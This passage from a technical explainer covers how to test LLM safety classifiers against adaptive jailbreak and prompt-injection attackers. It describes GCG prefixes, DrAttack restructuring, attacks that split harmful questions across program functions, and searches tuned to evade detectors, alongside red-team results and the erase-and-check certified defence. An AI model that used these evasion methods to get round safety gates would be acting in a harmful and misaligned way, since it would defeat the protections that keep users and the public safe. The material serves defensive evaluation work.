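They tested both on fixed prompt injections and against an attacking model. They used reinforcement learning to train the attacker separately against each defended model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B.

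| Training | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Activation matching | 29.6% | 37.0% |

A developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have chosen the method that did worse against the trained attacker. The two columns come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show how much damage the adaptation alone did. But Shah and colleagues report that output matching did better against the fixed attacks overall, not only on this benchmark.

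On Gemma-4-E4B-it, activation matching and output matching both reduced the success of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither withstood the trained attacker. Activation matching did better than output matching against that attacker on four of the five models. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, output matching was more robust, but the model became worse at its ordinary tasks.

### A test protocol

To find out whether removing a shortcut has made a gate more resistant, a developer can

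1. write down the threat model, which covers what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success,
2. keep whole families of prefixes out of training and out of every choice of settings,
3. compare each prefix with neutral text of the same length,
4. set the threshold on separate harmless prompts, to the same false positive rate for every gate,
5. fix the number of attempts per request and report success at several points up to that number, and
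6. run the same attack from scratch on an uncorrected gate trained on the same data.

A threat model has to specify what access the attacker has to the defended system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who uses one fixed attack, one who can query the defended system for up to 10 rounds and read its responses, and one who reuses attacks optimized against a different system. A gate that withstands the fixed attack might fail against the other two attackers.

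An attack should count as successful only if the attacker gets something harmful, since an attack that gets past the gate may also worsen the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to put it back together. The researchers tested how two such attacks affected accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without either attack, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The wide gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

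*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested its gate on attacks that were not in its training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the gate caught all 60 prompts with GCG-style noise but none of the 60 from DrAttack, which restructures the request. Reporting only the GCG-style results would have been misleading. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught every DrAttack prompt without flagging any of 2,000 harmless ones, but anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing an attack needs a new family of attacks for the final test.

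*ExpGuard* (2026) describes a gate retrained on 270 jailbreaks from a generator called AutoDAN-Turbo. The retrained gate did better than all its competitors on four kinds of attack, but one of the four was AutoDAN-Turbo, so its result on that attack measures how well it recognizes jailbreaks from a generator it was trained on.

The test needs neutral controls because any prefix lengthens the prompt and moves the request further from the start. The control could be an equally long sentence about the weather for a readable prefix, or the same number of random tokens for a string of meaningless tokens. If the control lowers the gate's score just as much, the attack doesn't depend on the prefix's particular wording, although the gate still has a problem. The developer should also put the attack prefix before harmless prompts to see whether the gate has merely learned to block the prefix.

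If the false positive rate isn't held fixed, a gate can look more resistant just because it blocks more of everything. This effect partly explains the apparent gains from removing the refusal shortcut.

The attack has to search for a new prefix on each gate because a prefix found on the uncorrected gate will often exploit the shortcut that the correction removed. Reusing that prefix would show that the correction worked on that shortcut, but not how long a new search would take. If the search needs 50 attempts on the uncorrected gate and 60 on the corrected one, the correction has added little security, even if it greatly reduced false alarms.

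### What no failures in 282 trials means

Even a perfect score on a fixed set of phrases supports only a narrow claim. After its repair, Qwen3Guard 8B had no failures on 282 harmful answers that began with one of three refusal phrases. If the true failure rate is q and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)²⁸². This drops to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/282) ≈ 0.0106,

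so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for those phrases is below about 1.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Even that figure is slightly too favourable. The repaired gate missed 50 of the 282 answers even with no phrase added, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* doesn't count those misses as failures. Only the other 232 could have changed from "harmful" to "harmless", which raises the bound to 1.3%.

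The bound also applies only to similar answers with the phrases in the same position. On the Aegis2 test set, the same repaired gate failed on 3 of 394 answers with a phrase at the start and on 13 with a phrase at the end.

The calculation treats the trials as random draws, so it doesn't apply to a phrase or prefix that an attacker finds by search and keeps because it works.

### Training on attacks

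Adversarial training trains the gate to minimize the worst-case error from the start of this section. For text, nobody can compute that error exactly, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ prefixes of 20 tokens. Developers therefore train on the attacks that people and programs have found so far, and the resulting gate may still fail on one that nobody has found.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a gate built this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had an input gate and an output gate trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, and on variations of those examples. This version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems. The attackers had to find a single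 strategy for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
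| Separate input and output gates | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One gate that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small gate, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger gate | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No strategy worked on all eight questions. These results are much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark can give, because the attackers could see what failed and try again.

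The ranking of the systems is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. Also, attempts by the same person aren't independent, and the payments and questions changed between systems.

The results also depend on who is attacking. In the paid programme, nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table. Experts outside the programme found such strategies, using automated tools and considerable effort. The experiments don't show how much of the resistance comes from training on attacks, since the systems also differ in architecture and underlying model.

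### AlignSentinel's adaptive test

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a prompt-injection detector, is the gate that comes closest to combining paired data with an adaptive test. It is designed to avoid blocking harmless instructions, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice. The detector takes the protected model's attention as input, which measures how strongly each token in the new text draws on each token of the higher-priority instruction. It then classifies the text as contradicting that instruction, agreeing with it or containing no instruction.

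Some of the training data resemble label-flipping pairs. For a coding assistant that must avoid endless loops, one prompt asks for code without them and another says the code may include them. The prompts are worded similarly, but only the second contradicts the assistant's instructions.

In the adaptive test, GCG rewrote each injected instruction for 50 steps to make the protected model give the attacker's chosen answer and to lower the detector's confidence that the text was an attack. The table shows the results before and after GCG for detectors built on three models. Attack success is measured without the detector.

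| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 0% to 5% | 48% to 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0% to 8% | 41% to 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 0% to 5% | 49% to 19% |

Jia and colleagues see a trade-off, since the instructions that evade the detector more often also work less often on the model. At most 5% to 8% of the rewritten attacks could have both evaded the detector and worked on the model.

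But the search may have been too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. It was short, and it gave evasion a weight of only 0.1. The published formula also appears to have the wrong sign. It adds −log p to the loss, where p is the detector's probability that the text is an attack, so minimizing that term would raise p when the attacker needs to lower it. This may be only a printing error, but if the experiment used the formula as written, the search favored prefixes that were easier to detect. A longer search with the corrected sign would show whether a determined attacker could evade the detector.

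### A guarantee from erasing tokens

Only a proof can rule out prefixes that nobody has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) sought such proofs for three toxicity gates. They drew a box around the gate's internal representations of known harmful prompts and used a verification program to check whether the gate would classify any point inside the box as safe. Every box they tested contained such points, even though the gates had scored well on ordinary tests. These points may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the result shows that the guarantee fails but does not provide a working attack.

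Kumar and colleagues get a guarantee by changing the procedure around the gate. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from a prompt and runs the gate on what remains. To defend against text added at the end, it

1. runs the gate on the whole prompt,
2. removes the last token and runs the gate again,
3. continues until it has removed d tokens, and
4. blocks the prompt if the gate flagged any of these versions.

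Suppose the gate flags a harmful request x, and an attacker adds up to d tokens after it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly x, so the procedure blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens are. The same argument works for a prefix if the procedure removes tokens from the beginning.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker searches, so the developer doesn't need to run any attacks to measure the guarantee. The procedure is certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the gate catches with nothing added. That share was 100% for DistilBERT on 120 harmful prompts and 92% for Llama 2 on 520. With erase-and-check and a large enough d, the DistilBERT gate that 12 tokens had defeated completely would catch all those attacked prompts.

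The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the gate catches without a prefix. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 15% of harmful requests in indirect wording, so erase-and-check would guarantee detection of 15% of them. If removing a shortcut helps the gate recognize more harmful requests without a prefix, the guarantee extends to those requests too. The guarantee doesn't cover prefixes longer than d tokens, or attackers who reword the request itself.

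### What the guarantee costs

Each extra check can block more harmless prompts. With d = 20 there are 21 checks. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, together they block at most 21% of harmless prompts, which happens when no harmless prompt triggers more than one check. They would block about 19% (1 − 0.99²¹) if the errors were independent, and 1% if the same prompts triggered every check.

The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker may put text in more places. The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens, including any the attacker added.

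| Text the attacker may add | Checks | False positive rate per check that guarantees at most 1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens, only at the start | 21 | 0.048% |
| Up to 20 tokens in one block, anywhere | 1,811 | 0.00055% |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 166,751 | 0.000006% |

In practice, the errors overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues found that false alarms stayed below 3% with Llama 2 and at about 2% with DistilBERT when they removed up to 30 tokens from the end of each prompt. DistilBERT did about as well when they removed blocks of tokens from anywhere in it, partly because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labelled safe. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster. Checking one prompt for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds, which is too slow for a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, so the false alarm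 rate could be higher on harmless questions that contain alarming words.

One version that needs less computation checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. Another repeatedly removes the token whose removal most raises the harm score, and caught over 94% after nine rounds. Neither has the guarantee, and the attacks were optimized against the gate alone, whereas an adaptive attacker would also target the erasing.

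Erasing text can also remove context that makes a prompt harmless. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a request for a bomb when the procedure removes the last word. If someone asks where to report a threat and then quotes it, the procedure would remove the question and the gate would judge the quotation alone. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about a request for a bomb followed by "Do not answer this", which a person could reasonably consider harmless. The more added text a guarantee covers, the more real context the gate has to ignore. A developer therefore has to choose d with the policy in mind, rather than make it as large as the computing budget allows.
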